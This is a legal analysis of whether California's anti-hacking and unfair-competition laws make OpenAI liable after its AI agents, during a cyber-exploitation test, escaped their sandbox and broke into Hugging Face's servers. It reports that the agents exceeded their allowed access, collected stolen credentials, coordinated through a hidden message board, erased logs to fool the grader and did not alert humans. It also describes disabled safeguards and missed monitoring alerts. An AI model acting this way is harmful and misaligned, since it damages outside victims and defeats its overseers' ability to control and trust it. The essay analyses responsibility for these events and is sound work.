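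The technical arrangements also differ. Comet's traffic reached Amazon from the customer's own computer, through the customer's account. OpenAI's agents used an outside server as a base for much of their activity, so OpenAI could argue that its machines were often one step removed from Hugging Face's. The parallel is weak because no consenting Hugging Face user operated that server. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability where an agent has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers. Ropes & Gray lists the law's treatment of agents that reach other companies' systems directly as an open question.

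The judges limited their holding to the Assistant's interactions with Amazon's site on the evidence before them, and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They described the purpose of the federal law as preventing "intentional intrusion onto someone else's computer", and hacking in particular, and thought that applying it to a shopping assistant would have stretched it. Applying an anti-hacking law to agents that exploited software flaws and collected credentials requires no similar stretch, at least with respect to the acts themselves.

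The ruling also leaves the law on permission largely unchanged. Because the panel decided the case on access, it didn't need to settle whether a customer can let an agent into an account against the site's wishes. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook, whereas Perplexity's had no direct contact with Amazon. Ropes & Gray adds that the court in *Power Ventures* had concentrated on authorisation and assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers.

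*Amazon v. Perplexity* does show that much can depend on who accessed a computer. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carries McCarthy's article, calls this a "whodunit" question. He expects courts to look more closely at what AI companies do to assist their users, and thinks a company that does too much will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor. With a shopping assistant, the user is an obvious alternative to the company. The Hugging Face intrusion involved no such user, so a court would have to find either that OpenAI accessed the computers or that nobody did.

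### The exemption for people doing their jobs

Section 502(h)(1) exempts acts a person commits within the scope of lawful employment, meaning acts "reasonably necessary to the performance of their work assignment". OpenAI might try to use this exemption because its engineers were running a hacking test as part of their job.

*Chrisman* offers some support. The court's other reason for rejecting the section 502 charge was the exemption for acts within the scope of employment, which it applied generously. An employer's disapproval does not by itself put an act outside that scope, so an officer who misused a police computer on duty could still be within it. OpenAI could argue that if looking up celebrities can fall within a police officer's job, launching an approved test certainly falls within an engineer's.

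The argument works best if the relevant act is launching the test. That position is awkward for OpenAI, because the company would come close to accepting that its staff's decisions, and not the agents' later choices, were the conduct in question. If the relevant act is instead the entry into Hugging Face's servers, the exemption fits poorly, because an act that nobody intended is hard to describe as reasonably necessary to someone's work. Nobody at OpenAI was assigned to break into Hugging Face, and the company itself calls the agents' actions "unintended".

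Chrisman's case also differs because he used his own employer's system. It gives little reason to think that an employer can authorise its staff to enter a stranger's system. An exemption that broad would defeat the statute, because a company could pay employees to hack its competitors and then say they were only doing their jobs. A court could block that result by relying on the word "lawful" before "employment". Professional security testers normally rely on permission from the system's owner.

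A smaller exemption, in (h)(2), covers employees who use computer services outside their lawful employment. It applies only to (c)(3), and only if the activity causes no injury or the services used are worth no more than $250. Section 502(i) then protects such an employee from prosecution for incidental violations of (c)(2), (c)(4) or (c)(7). The exemption seems intended for minor personal use of a computer. A court would probably not apply it to an intrusion that altered another company's systems, and it gives no protection against the contaminant offence in (c)(8).

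Neither exemption clearly helps OpenAI as a company. Both are written for employees, and LASST is suing the businesses that ran the test, not the engineers. OpenAI could reply that a corporation acts only through its employees, so it isn't liable if their acts were exempt. That argument has some force for the decision to start the test, but much less for the break-in, which no employee carried out.

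## Causing access: when an agent's act is the company's act

"OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," LASST writes in its complaint. Its reason, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm". A developer builds the model, and a deployer puts it to work. These are often different companies, as when a bank runs a customer service agent on a model it rents from OpenAI. OpenAI did both in the July test, so LASST doesn't have to say which role makes a company responsible.

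LASST's sentence is a conclusion, and a court would want the steps behind it. They seem to be these:

1. The agents accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission.
2. OpenAI built the models, launched the agents and set their tasks.
3. Running the agents caused the access.
4. OpenAI therefore accessed the computers, or caused them to be accessed.

OpenAI has admitted the intrusion and that the agents were its own. The open questions are whether running them "caused" the access in the CDAFA's sense, and whether that is enough to make OpenAI the violator. The difficulty, as Mishcon de Reya describes it, is that the agents' conduct would probably be illegal under federal law if a human had done it, but no individual operator directed it.

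LASST could connect OpenAI to the intrusion in three ways. It could treat the agents as tools that OpenAI used, rely on the statute's words "causes to be accessed", or compare the agents to employees whose employer is liable for their wrongs. The first two appear in the court order LASST wants, which would forbid OpenAI from accessing computers, or causing them to be accessed, without authorisation, "themselves or through artificial intelligence agents". The employee comparison is closer to the everyday sense of being "responsible for" someone's conduct, but it is the weakest of the three.

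### The agent as a tool

On this view, the software was a tool and OpenAI itself entered Hugging Face's systems, just as a burglar who opens a window with a crowbar has opened the window. LASST has good reason to want this result, because the clauses on taking data and introducing malicious code don't mention causing. If OpenAI only caused the access, LASST might have to rely on clause (c)(7) alone.

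The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity decision gives the tool theory some support. The judges called the shopping Assistant a tool and treated its user as the person who accessed Amazon. In OpenAI's test, the only user was OpenAI. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that American judges often consult, similarly treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

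In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which Porsche's remote software update had damaged a vehicle's system. A federal court in Georgia found that the complaint adequately alleged the intent that the federal anti-hacking law requires, although Porsche had not meant to do any damage.

But Porsche sent its update to the car that the update damaged, and nobody at OpenAI sent an agent to Hugging Face. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* states, "No human directed any of this." Suppose a driver parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and the car rolls into a fence. The car is a tool, and only the driver used it. Most people would readily say that the driver caused the damage, but they would hesitate to say that the driver drove into the fence. The tool theory helps rule out other culprits, since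 a program cannot be one, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face.

### "Causes to be accessed"

Clause (c)(7) covers a person who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" any computer. Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, so "causes" should cover people who did not access the computer themselves. The private investigator Anthony Pellicano, who paid a police officer to search police databases, is an easy example. LASST's case is harder because OpenAI asked for a good test score, not for the break-in that resulted.

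According to Lotz, LASST ties the violation to decisions OpenAI made before the intrusion, including disabling the agents' cyber guardrails and giving them tasks they could not solve as intended. Law360 instead summarises the complaint as faulting OpenAI for "failing to rein in hundreds of rogue AI agents". The difference may matter because it is harder to argue that a company caused an intrusion by failing to stop it than by setting it in motion.

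Section 502(j) seems at first to solve LASST's problem. It provides that a person who "causes, by any means, the access of a computer" in one jurisdiction from another "is deemed to have personally accessed" the computer in each jurisdiction. "By any means" easily covers an AI agent. The provision might also treat a company that caused access as having accessed the computer itself, so that the clauses that don't mention causing access would apply too.

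The subsection is much narrower than those phrases suggest:

- It applies only when the access crosses from one jurisdiction into another. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so LASST would have to show where Hugging Face's servers were, and perhaps also the outside server that the agents used as a base.
- It applies "for purposes of bringing a civil or a criminal action". The most natural reading is that it settles where someone can face a lawsuit or a prosecution. A hacker in Nevada cannot escape a California court by saying that he never left home.
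- It doesn't define "causes" or remove the requirement in (c)(7) that the person act knowingly.

So 502(j) probably can't support the claim by itself. But it does show that the legislature was willing to treat someone who causes access as having accessed the computer, which gives LASST a reasonable argument for reading "causes" in (c)(7) broadly.

OpenAI could argue that the legislature knew how to attribute one party's hacking to another and did so only for children. Section 502(e)(1), which lets the owners of hacked computers sue, makes parents liable for what their minor children do. This argument has limited force because the rule about parents applies only to suits by owners, and LASST is not bringing one. The rule also deals with liability for someone else's act, whereas causing access is the company's own act.

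The standard jury instructions will give a court little help. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2025) requires proof that the defendant "knowingly" did one of the acts the statute lists. It leaves a blank for the act, so a judge could insert "caused to be accessed", but would then have to explain the phrase to the jury.

### How direct the cause must be

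There are at least three ways to read "causes", and the claim looks very different under each.

Under the loosest test, but-for causation, OpenAI caused the access if it would not have happened without OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI plainly meets this test, but so do the person who left 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and the researchers who designed ExploitGym. A test that all of them meet can't be sufficient on its own for a criminal statute, although the word "knowingly" would excuse most of them.

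OpenAI will presumably prefer the strictest reading, on which a person causes access only by directing someone or something to enter a particular computer. This reading fits Pellicano and ordinary speech, since someone who "causes a letter to be sent" has usually asked for it to be sent. The rule of lenity also supports it. On this reading, LASST's (c)(7) claim probably fails, because no one at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Oddly, though, a person who released a program to break into whatever computers it could find would also have caused no access, because that person didn't direct it at any particular one.

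A reading based on foreseeability lies between the two. In civil cases, California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and whether the defendant should have expected the kind of thing that happened afterwards. The exact victim need not be predictable. Someone who burns brush on a dry, windy day can be liable if the fire destroys a neighbour's barn, even if they never thought about that barn. For July, the question is whether OpenAI should have expected its agents to break into *some* outside company's computers.

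Several of OpenAI's choices count against it here. It ran a test whose whole purpose was to have agents exploit software flaws, and it did so without its production classifiers, the filters meant to keep a model from high-risk hacking. It included tasks that none of its models had solved, and it connected the agents to an internal copy of Artifactory, a software tool that turned out to offer a way onto the internet. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised Artifactory deployment offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, after which the agents quickly rebuilt their message board. How much OpenAI's staff understood by then bears on the separate question of knowledge.

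The Attorney General of California makes the same argument in the state's suit, blaming OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment". According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The total alone doesn't show how many of those incidents happened before July, and later ones could not have warned anyone.

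In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo points out that the paper introducing ExploitGym, which appeared on 11 May, before the intrusion, already described agents actively searching for lines of attack, and that some of its sixteen authors were from OpenAI. The paper is useful evidence of how agents behave on the test, but weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected them to leave the test environment, since the test rewards searching for lines of attack.

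OpenAI would reply that nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. The agents had to find a previously unknown flaw, get out through it, work out that Hugging Face might hold something useful, and then break in, and OpenAI had designed the environment to prevent the first of these steps. This is a strong objection to the claim that OpenAI directed the attack, but a much weaker one to the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because it mainly shows that OpenAI could not have predicted who the victim would be. According to LASST, agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory by 26 May, about six weeks before the July escape, so an escape from this environment was not a remote possibility.

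OpenAI might also argue that the agents' own decisions broke the chain of causation. A third party's free and deliberate wrong does sometimes break it, which is why a shop that sells a kitchen knife is not usually liable for a stabbing. But that principle concerns people, who can be held responsible in the seller's place. If software can't be a legal person, it is hard to see why its "decision" should relieve the company that launched it of liability. The argument would also be close to the defence that section 1714.46 bars, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

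Foreseeability seems the best of the three readings. It gives "causes" a meaning beyond "accesses" without covering everyone whose actions came before a break-in. But foreseeability comes from negligence law, and (c)(7) requires that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST must prove this even if it shows that OpenAI should have foreseen an intrusion.

### The agent as an employee

If a delivery driver runs a red light on the job and hits someone, the driver's employer usually pays, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. Section 2338 of California's Civil Code contains part of this rule. It makes a principal, the party for whom an agent acts, responsible for the agent's negligence in the principal's business, including wrongful acts the agent commits "in and as a part of the transaction of such business".

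Employer liability would help LASST because an employer can be liable for an employee's act without having done anything wrong itself. LASST wouldn't need to show that OpenAI foresaw the intrusion. The agents were also working on the task OpenAI had set, so the intrusion looks like something they did on the job.

Agency law is hard to apply here because it is about people. The California Civil Code's *Definition Of Agency* (2010) defines an agent as "one who represents another" in dealings with third persons, and provides that "any person may be an agent". The notes to the state's jury instructions, reproduced in Nakase Wade's *California Jury Instruction CACI 3700 Introduction to Vicarious Responsibility* (2020), describe agency as a relation that arises when one person authorises another. OpenAI's agents were not persons, and they did not represent the company to Hugging Face in any ordinary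 sense, since Hugging Face did not know whose they were.

A judge might be willing to extend the definition to software. One common justification for employer liability is that a business should bear the losses its operations tend to produce, and that reasoning applies whether a human or a program does the work. Software also has no money to pay a victim, so the case for holding the company liable is stronger than it is with a human employee.

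A second problem is harder to fix by analogy. An employer's liability is derivative, so the employee must first have committed a wrong. Section 502(c) applies to "any person who commits" one of the listed acts. If an AI agent isn't a person, it hasn't violated the CDAFA, and there is no violation for which OpenAI could be derivatively liable. LASST would have to persuade the court to treat the AI agent as a person both in deciding whether it was OpenAI's legal agent and in deciding whether it violated the statute.

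Section 2339 rules out the remaining basis for holding OpenAI responsible. It makes a principal responsible for an agent's other wrongs only if the principal authorised or ratified them. OpenAI did not authorise the entry. Ratifying an act means adopting it afterwards as one's own, and in California a principal can do this only if the agent claimed to be acting for the principal at the time, which these agents did not do.

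A company can still be liable if it replaces its staff with software. When a factory's machine injures a visitor, the factory's liability depends on what it did in building, setting up and running the machine, not on whether the machine was an employee. In this case, the question is whether OpenAI's own conduct falls under the statute's word "causes".

### Limits under the Unfair Competition Law

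LASST is suing under the UCL, which has its own case law on liability for what others do. Of those decisions, OpenAI is most likely to quote *People v. Toomey* (Newsom, 1984). Bill Toomey ran a company that sold discount coupons for Reno casinos, mostly through commissioned telephone sellers and independent distributors, and the state sued over misleading sales pitches. The appeals court wrote that vicarious liability, which is liability for another's wrong based on one's relationship with that person, "has no application" under the UCL.

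That line would be very bad for LASST on its own, but in the next sentence Justice Newsom wrote that the company could "of course" be liable for its employees' violations. The restriction protected Toomey as an individual, who could be liable only if he had personally taken part. The court found that he had, because he wrote the sales scripts, decided what went into the coupon packages and set the refund policy. He had "unbridled control" over the practices. He was also responsible for the distributors' sales, since he had supplied them with coupons and pitches.

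In *Emery v. Visa* (California Court of Appeal, 2002), the company was not liable. Foreign lotteries had mailed illegal offers to Californians and accepted payment by Visa card. Paul Emery sued Visa, arguing that it was responsible for the more than 14 million merchants who took its cards. The court rejected his claim because Visa had no contracts with those merchants and no part in the mailings. It quoted *Toomey* on vicarious liability and required both personal participation and unbridled control. It also held that knowing about a crime, or failing to prevent it, is not enough to make a company an accomplice. LASST should therefore be careful with the "failing to rein in" version of its argument.

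OpenAI's position is much more like Toomey's than Visa's. It supplied the models, ran the test and decided which safeguards to switch off. One could object that OpenAI lacked unbridled control because the agents escaped. LASST's own lawyers have made that objection easier to raise by describing AI agents in other incidents as "acting without human control" in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint. But the court in *Toomey* looked at control over business practices, and Toomey did not listen in on every call. LASST's argument would be stronger if it defined OpenAI's practice as running hacking tests in this way, which OpenAI clearly controlled.

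Another appeals court has since questioned the *Toomey* rule. In *People v. JTH Tax, Inc.* (Lambden, 2013), it upheld a judgment against Liberty Tax Service, a chain of tax preparers, based partly on its franchisees' misleading advertisements. According to the law firm Severson, the judges reasoned that ordinary agency principles apply under the UCL and that *Toomey* and *Emery* are "mistaken" if they hold otherwise. Lathrop GPM's *Franchisor Found Vicariously Liable for Franchisee Advertising* notes that Liberty controlled the advertising far more closely than protecting its trademark required. The older test survives, though. A federal court quoted it in a UCL suit against Best Buy and Toshiba, in a passage that Severson reproduces.

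A San Francisco trial judge may choose between conflicting appeal decisions. The choice may not matter much for OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, because causing access through its own test is participation under any of those decisions. It could matter a great deal for the other defendant, the OpenAI Foundation. If the judge follows *Toomey* and *Emery*, controlling the company would not be enough, and LASST would need evidence that the Foundation took part in the decisions about testing.

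### Trying the theories on other cases

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked in August why no one was charging OpenAI under the federal anti-hacking law, and how the intrusion differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm, a self-copying program that spread across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He gave it no further instructions after that. In *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the law required intent to access computers without authorisation but did not require intent to cause damage.

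The Morris case helps LASST on attribution. Morris did not choose each computer or type the commands to enter it, but the court still treated the worm's entries as his. The case helps much less on knowledge, because Morris built the worm to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a closed environment. A commenter called M made this point on Schneier's blog, writing that prosecutors had proved Morris's intent and that the July incident "looks more like recklessness".

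Cohen and colleagues are more confident. They argue that disabling safeguards on a highly capable model while leaving it a network connection supports a plausible claim of recklessness, though they acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. But the federal provision they rely on applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and recklessly causes damage as a result, so the recklessness concerns the damage. A prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face, which is the point in dispute.

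Suppose a company hires an outside security tester to break into its own network, and the tester breaks into a stranger's instead. If the company supplied the wrong addresses, it caused the access. If it supplied the right ones and the tester mistyped them, the company would probably not be liable, because businesses don't usually answer for an independent contractor's wrongs, though there are exceptions for especially dangerous work. OpenAI can't rely on that rule, because it had no contractor between itself and the agents. The agents also didn't reach Hugging Face by mistake, since they went there to look for information about the test. But how OpenAI set up the job still matters, as it does for the company that hires a tester.

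When an employee breaks into a computer system without being told to, the employer's liability depends largely on why he did it. A salesman who reads his former wife's email from his desk is acting for himself, but one who breaks into a competitor's customer list to meet a quota is doing his job in a forbidden way. California courts may hold the employer liable in the second case even if it had banned the method. OpenAI's agents resemble the second salesman. For the reasons above, the employer's liability can't simply transfer to software, but the comparison supports LASST on foreseeability because a business that rewards results should expect some of its workers to cheat to get them.

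The hardest comparison for LASST is a case in which a customer rents GPT-5.6 Sol, connects it to software tools and gives it a task, and the agent breaks into a third company's computer. OpenAI would be the developer but not the deployer. Under the Perplexity decision, the customer, as the user, would be the obvious person to have accessed the computer, unless OpenAI had done so much for the customer that it crossed the line Eric Goldman describes.

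The employer analogy doesn't help much either. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza*, the California Supreme Court held that a franchisor is liable for the acts of a franchisee's employees only if it has a general right of control over matters such as their hiring, supervision and day-to-day behaviour. Lathrop GPM's *California District Court Dismisses Fraud Complaint Against Franchisor* reports that in 2017 a federal court dismissed a claim that the tax firm Jackson Hewitt was liable for fraud by a franchisee's rogue employee. A developer that only rents out a model has less control than most franchisors. Clause (c)(6) of the CDAFA does cover a person who provides "a means of accessing" a computer in violation of the law, but only if they do so knowingly.

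A ruling that OpenAI caused the July intrusion would therefore not make it liable for everything its customers' agents do. LASST's requested order goes further than the July facts because it would cover agents that OpenAI and its Foundation "develop, deploy, modify, or use", and "develop" could include a model that someone else is running. The order would be narrowed by applying only to knowing access, but even a judge who accepted LASST's whole theory might limit it to agents that OpenAI runs itself.

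## Knowingly: whose knowledge counts

All three CDAFA clauses that LASST appears to rely on begin with the word "knowingly". The UCL requires no guilty state of mind, but a plaintiff who bases a UCL claim on another statute has to prove everything that statute requires. Knowledge is the hardest part of the claim because the agents that broke in may not be capable of it in the legal sense, and OpenAI says its human staff connected the company to the intrusion only on 20 July, a week after it ended.

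LASST alleges both that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers had actual knowledge or were willfully blind. The second allegation fits LASST's stated aim better. Tyler Whitmer told Lotz that he wants the law to tie such harms "back to a responsible human" or company.

### What a defendant has to know

Section 7 of the Penal Code defines "knowingly" for the whole code. It requires "only a knowledge that the facts exist" that bring an act within the law, and a defendant need not know that the act is illegal. OpenAI therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that its engineers had never heard of the CDAFA. The harder question is which facts someone must have known, and there are three candidates:

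- **That the agents were accessing a computer.** Clause (c)(7) clearly requires this, or knowledge that one's conduct would cause such access.
- **That they had no permission.** The clause reads "knowingly and without permission", so a court could decide that "knowingly" applies only to the access. Section 7 points the other way, because the lack of permission is one of the facts that make the access an offence. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook's letter telling Power to stop settled the point.
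- **That the computer belonged to Hugging Face.** This is probably unnecessary. The clause covers "any computer", and a burglar doesn't need to know whose house he is in.

LASST mainly has to prove that someone at OpenAI knew the test agents were getting into outside computers, or would do so. Permission is unlikely to be the main dispute, because anyone who knew that the agents were running commands on a stranger's production servers would also have known that they had no permission to be there.

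The words "or would do so" matter because OpenAI's main decisions came before the break-in. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential draft by the American Law Institute, a person knows that a result will follow if he is aware that it is "practically certain". A man who blows up a plane to collect insurance on its cargo knows that the passengers will die, even if he would rather they survived. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's statement that the agents' actions were "unintended" doesn't rebut an allegation of knowledge. But practical certainty is hard to prove, and LASST would prefer a lower standard.

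California has not adopted the Model Penal Code, but one of its own cases helps LASST somewhat. In *People v. Holford* (1965), the state's Supreme Court held that a driver who leaves the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt is guilty if he knew of the injury, or knew that the accident was of a kind in which one would reasonably expect an injury. LASST could argue that it is likewise enough if OpenAI's staff knew facts from which anyone would expect a break-in. The comparison is imperfect, because *Holford*'s rule concerns a driver who knows that an accident has already happened. The court was also supplying a mental element that the hit-and-run statute lacked, whereas the legislature wrote "knowingly" into the CDAFA.

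### The agents' written reasoning

The evidence that the agents knew what they were doing comes from their chains of thought, the text they produced while working out their next steps. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST cites METR's report as finding that some agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and that agents "did not attempt to notify humans". LASST also cites an OpenAI blog post in which another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking".

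If a human employee had written those words in a notebook before breaking in, it would be easy to conclude that he knew he was entering a computer system and wasn't supposed to. Courts can't look inside human minds either, so they routinely infer knowledge from what people say and do. The agents also acted consistently with their words, collecting credentials and using them to reach data that Hugging Face kept private.

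People who know they have done wrong often try to hide it, and the agents did something similar. OpenAI writes that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, and that their reasoning was very explicit about the deception. But they were trying to fool the automated grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. So the cover-up is good evidence that the agents expected to lose marks for cheating, but weaker evidence that they understood they were trespassing.

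The agents' written reasoning may be an incomplete record of what influenced them. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models often fail to mention, in their written reasoning, a hint that changed their answer. But that finding mainly concerns omissions, and LASST is relying on what the agents did write. The agents also differed from one another. METR's investigators found one that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Under this theory, though, LASST needs to show only that one agent understood what it was doing and went ahead.

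The legal obstacle is more serious. Section 7 extends the CDAFA's word "person" to corporations but doesn't mention software. No court is known to have found that an AI model knew something under a criminal statute. A judge could easily accept that an agent's text accurately described what it was doing and still hold that only a person or a company can act "knowingly".

LASST could use *People v. Goldsmith* (2014) to get the agents' transcripts admitted as evidence, if someone can vouch for how OpenAI's systems recorded them. In that case, the California Supreme Court allowed images and data from a red-light camera, partly because the hearsay rule covers statements by people and a machine doesn't make statements in that sense. OpenAI could then reply that something incapable of making a statement is also incapable of knowing. The two questions are legally separate, so LASST could win one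 and lose the other, but it would sound odd to argue that the agents can know things but can't make statements.

The transcripts would be useful even if the court rejected the first pleading entirely. They help show that the entry was deliberate in the ordinary sense, and that the agents had no indication that they had permission. They also show what OpenAI's staff would have read if they had looked.

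### Passing an agent's knowledge to the company

Even if an AI agent can know things, LASST has to connect that knowledge to OpenAI. For human agents, section 2332 of the Civil Code largely makes this connection by treating a principal as having notice of whatever its agent has notice of and ought, "in good faith and the exercise of ordinary care and diligence", to pass on. For example, a company is treated as having notice of a gas leak that its night watchman found but forgot to report.

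The rule doesn't depend on whether the agent actually told anyone. METR's finding that the agents notified no humans therefore wouldn't defeat it. But applying the section to software raises several problems:

1. California's definition of a legal agent refers to persons, as with employer liability.
2. The section assumes that the agent had a duty to speak. It is hard to say that a program "ought" to report something, unless this means that its developer should have built it to do so, and that is a complaint about the developer.
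3. Courts generally don't pass on the knowledge of an agent who is working against the principal. OpenAI could point out that the agents were trying to deceive its own scoring system. LASST could answer that they were still pursuing the task OpenAI had set and had no separate interest to serve.
4. The section speaks of "notice", which in the Civil Code can include facts that a careful person would have discovered by asking. A judge may refuse to treat that as the knowledge a criminal statute requires.

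Together, these points make the first pleading unlikely to succeed. Section 2332 helps LASST much more when applied to OpenAI's human employees. An engineer who responds to security alerts is clearly expected to report what he finds, so his knowledge can count as the company's even if no executive heard about it.

LASST might also try to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do this with a bank whose staff had each seen part of a customer's reportable cash withdrawals. Otherwise, a large company could avoid knowledge by dividing up its work. The decision doesn't bind a California judge, and combining employees' knowledge wouldn't help LASST if none of them had seen an agent enter an outside computer.

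### What OpenAI's staff had seen

LASST's second pleading depends on a series of warning signs. Law360 summarises the complaint as saying OpenAI "knew" its agents were "running amok without proper safeguards". OpenAI supplies most of the dates, but many of the facts in its report come from its investigations after the intrusion. The table separates what happened from what OpenAI's staff knew at the time, according to OpenAI.

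| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | OpenAI left off the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking | Staff chose this in order to measure the models' full abilities |
| 8–13 May | During training, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet, and others began leaving one another notes | No sign that anyone noticed |
| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and "instances of disallowed internet access" |
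| 26 June | Agents took administrator control of Artifactory, an internal software tool | No sign that anyone noticed that day |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and OpenAI took it offline | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control |
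| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilt the tool with new restrictions | Staff understood one of the flaws well enough to report it to the tool's maker |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | Not public |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | No sign that anyone noticed |

Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several of these signs. The Attorney General of California alleges that the company "ignored or missed" them. The difference between ignoring and missing a sign matters under a law that requires knowledge, because a person can ignore only what he has noticed. The table includes examples of both. On-call staff noticed the activity on 27 June and decided that the test could continue, but nobody seems to have seen the agents reach the internet on 8 July.

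OpenAI's account of how it learned of the attack is fairly plausible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed a breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. This suggests that the people who sent the inquiry did not suspect OpenAI was responsible, though it is little evidence of what other teams knew. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and it linked the alert to the breach on 20 July. According to the attorney general, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. That description omits OpenAI's own alert. On either version, OpenAI learned of the attack too late to meet the CDAFA's knowledge requirement.

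OpenAI's responders identified the message board on 27 June, but the company writes that the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Willison, drawing on OpenAI's August talk, adds that the company deleted the agents' messages when it dealt with the outage. Someone must have known the messages were there, unless staff cleared them along with everything else. OpenAI says it preserved the tool's storage, so the messages may still exist. Under section 2332, the responders' knowledge could count against the company even if its leaders were unaware of the board or its significance.

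### Willful blindness

Since LASST may have no proof of actual knowledge, it also pleads willful blindness. The leading definition comes from the US Supreme Court case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Global-Tech's subsidiary Pentalpha bought one, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its own product infringed any patents. It didn't tell him it had copied SEB's design, and he failed to find SEB's patent.

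The Court held that inducing someone to infringe a patent requires knowledge, but that willful blindness can take its place. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. Pentalpha met both requirements because it knew how valuable SEB's design was and didn't tell its lawyer that it had copied that design. The Court rejected the lower court's easier test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which is close to what LASST could most readily prove against OpenAI. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge.

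Four states of mind are easy to confuse here. Applied to OpenAI's tests, they would look like this:

- **Actual knowledge:** an employee sees that agents are inside another company's servers and lets the test continue.
- **Willful blindness:** an employee strongly suspects this and tells colleagues not to open the logs.
- **Recklessness:** an employee knows there is a serious risk that agents will break into someone's servers and runs the test anyway.
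- **Negligence:** nobody thinks about the risk, although a careful company would have.

*Global-Tech* interpreted federal patent law, so it doesn't control what "knowingly" means in a California statute. No published decision appears to have applied willful blindness to the CDAFA. California's False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the government, defines "knowingly" to include both deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. OpenAI could argue that the legislature broadened the word there and chose not to in section 7. LASST would answer that willful blindness is an old way of proving knowledge and needs no special definition. That answer seems reasonable for deliberate ignorance but is much weaker for recklessness, which fits the public evidence better.

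In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court held that banks had to know of the specific wrong they were assisting to be liable for aiding it, and that general awareness of wrongdoing wasn't enough. A bankruptcy trustee had accused several banks of helping a company's managers steal from it. He alleged that the banks had noticed highly suspicious transactions, including large cash withdrawals that the managers carried out in duffel bags. *Casey* concerned civil liability for aiding someone else, which is a different claim from LASST's. OpenAI will probably still cite it, because the company could have known that something was badly wrong with the agents without knowing that they were breaking into other companies' computers.

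### From OpenAI's network to a stranger's

The evidence gets thinner as the required knowledge gets closer to the CDAFA offence:

1. *Staff knew that agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems.* OpenAI admits this for 27 June and again for 5 July.
2. *Staff knew that agents had reached the internet against OpenAI's rules.* One team saw this around 26 May. It is unclear who else learned of it.
3. *Staff knew that agents had entered an outside computer without its owner's permission.* There is no public evidence that anyone did before 20 July.
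4. *Staff knew that restarting the tests would almost certainly lead to such an entry.* There is no public evidence of this either.

The third step does not follow automatically from the second. OpenAI had "disallowed" the internet access, but the websites' owners may have had no objection. An agent that reads a public web page can violate OpenAI's rules without hacking the site. To show knowledge of hacking, LASST needs evidence of what the team saw the agents do once they were online.

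Such evidence may exist. On the same day, 26 May, other agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found in public to create a repository on its platform. OpenAI has found no evidence of a link to the July intrusion, but LASST doesn't need one to prove knowledge. If an employee saw in May that agents were using strangers' credentials, the company had reason to expect them to do it again. Constantin reports that the complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites. These incidents came to light only after July, so they help LASST prove knowledge only if someone at OpenAI noticed them earlier.

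LASST's strongest fact at the fourth step is the restart on 7 July, two days after responders found the compromise. OpenAI can reply that it had repaired the system before then. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt tool failed on 6 July. If staff honestly believed that the repairs had worked, they didn't believe that an escape was highly probable, let alone certain. That belief would have turned out to be wrong within about a day, but staff who held it, even carelessly, would not have known that an escape would follow.

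Willful blindness also requires deliberate avoidance, and OpenAI's conduct in early July mostly helps its defense. Its staff investigated the alert, took the tool offline, kept a copy of its storage and reported the flaw to the tool's maker. People who are trying to avoid learning something don't usually do those things. Resuming the tests was risky, but it wasn't a way of avoiding information.

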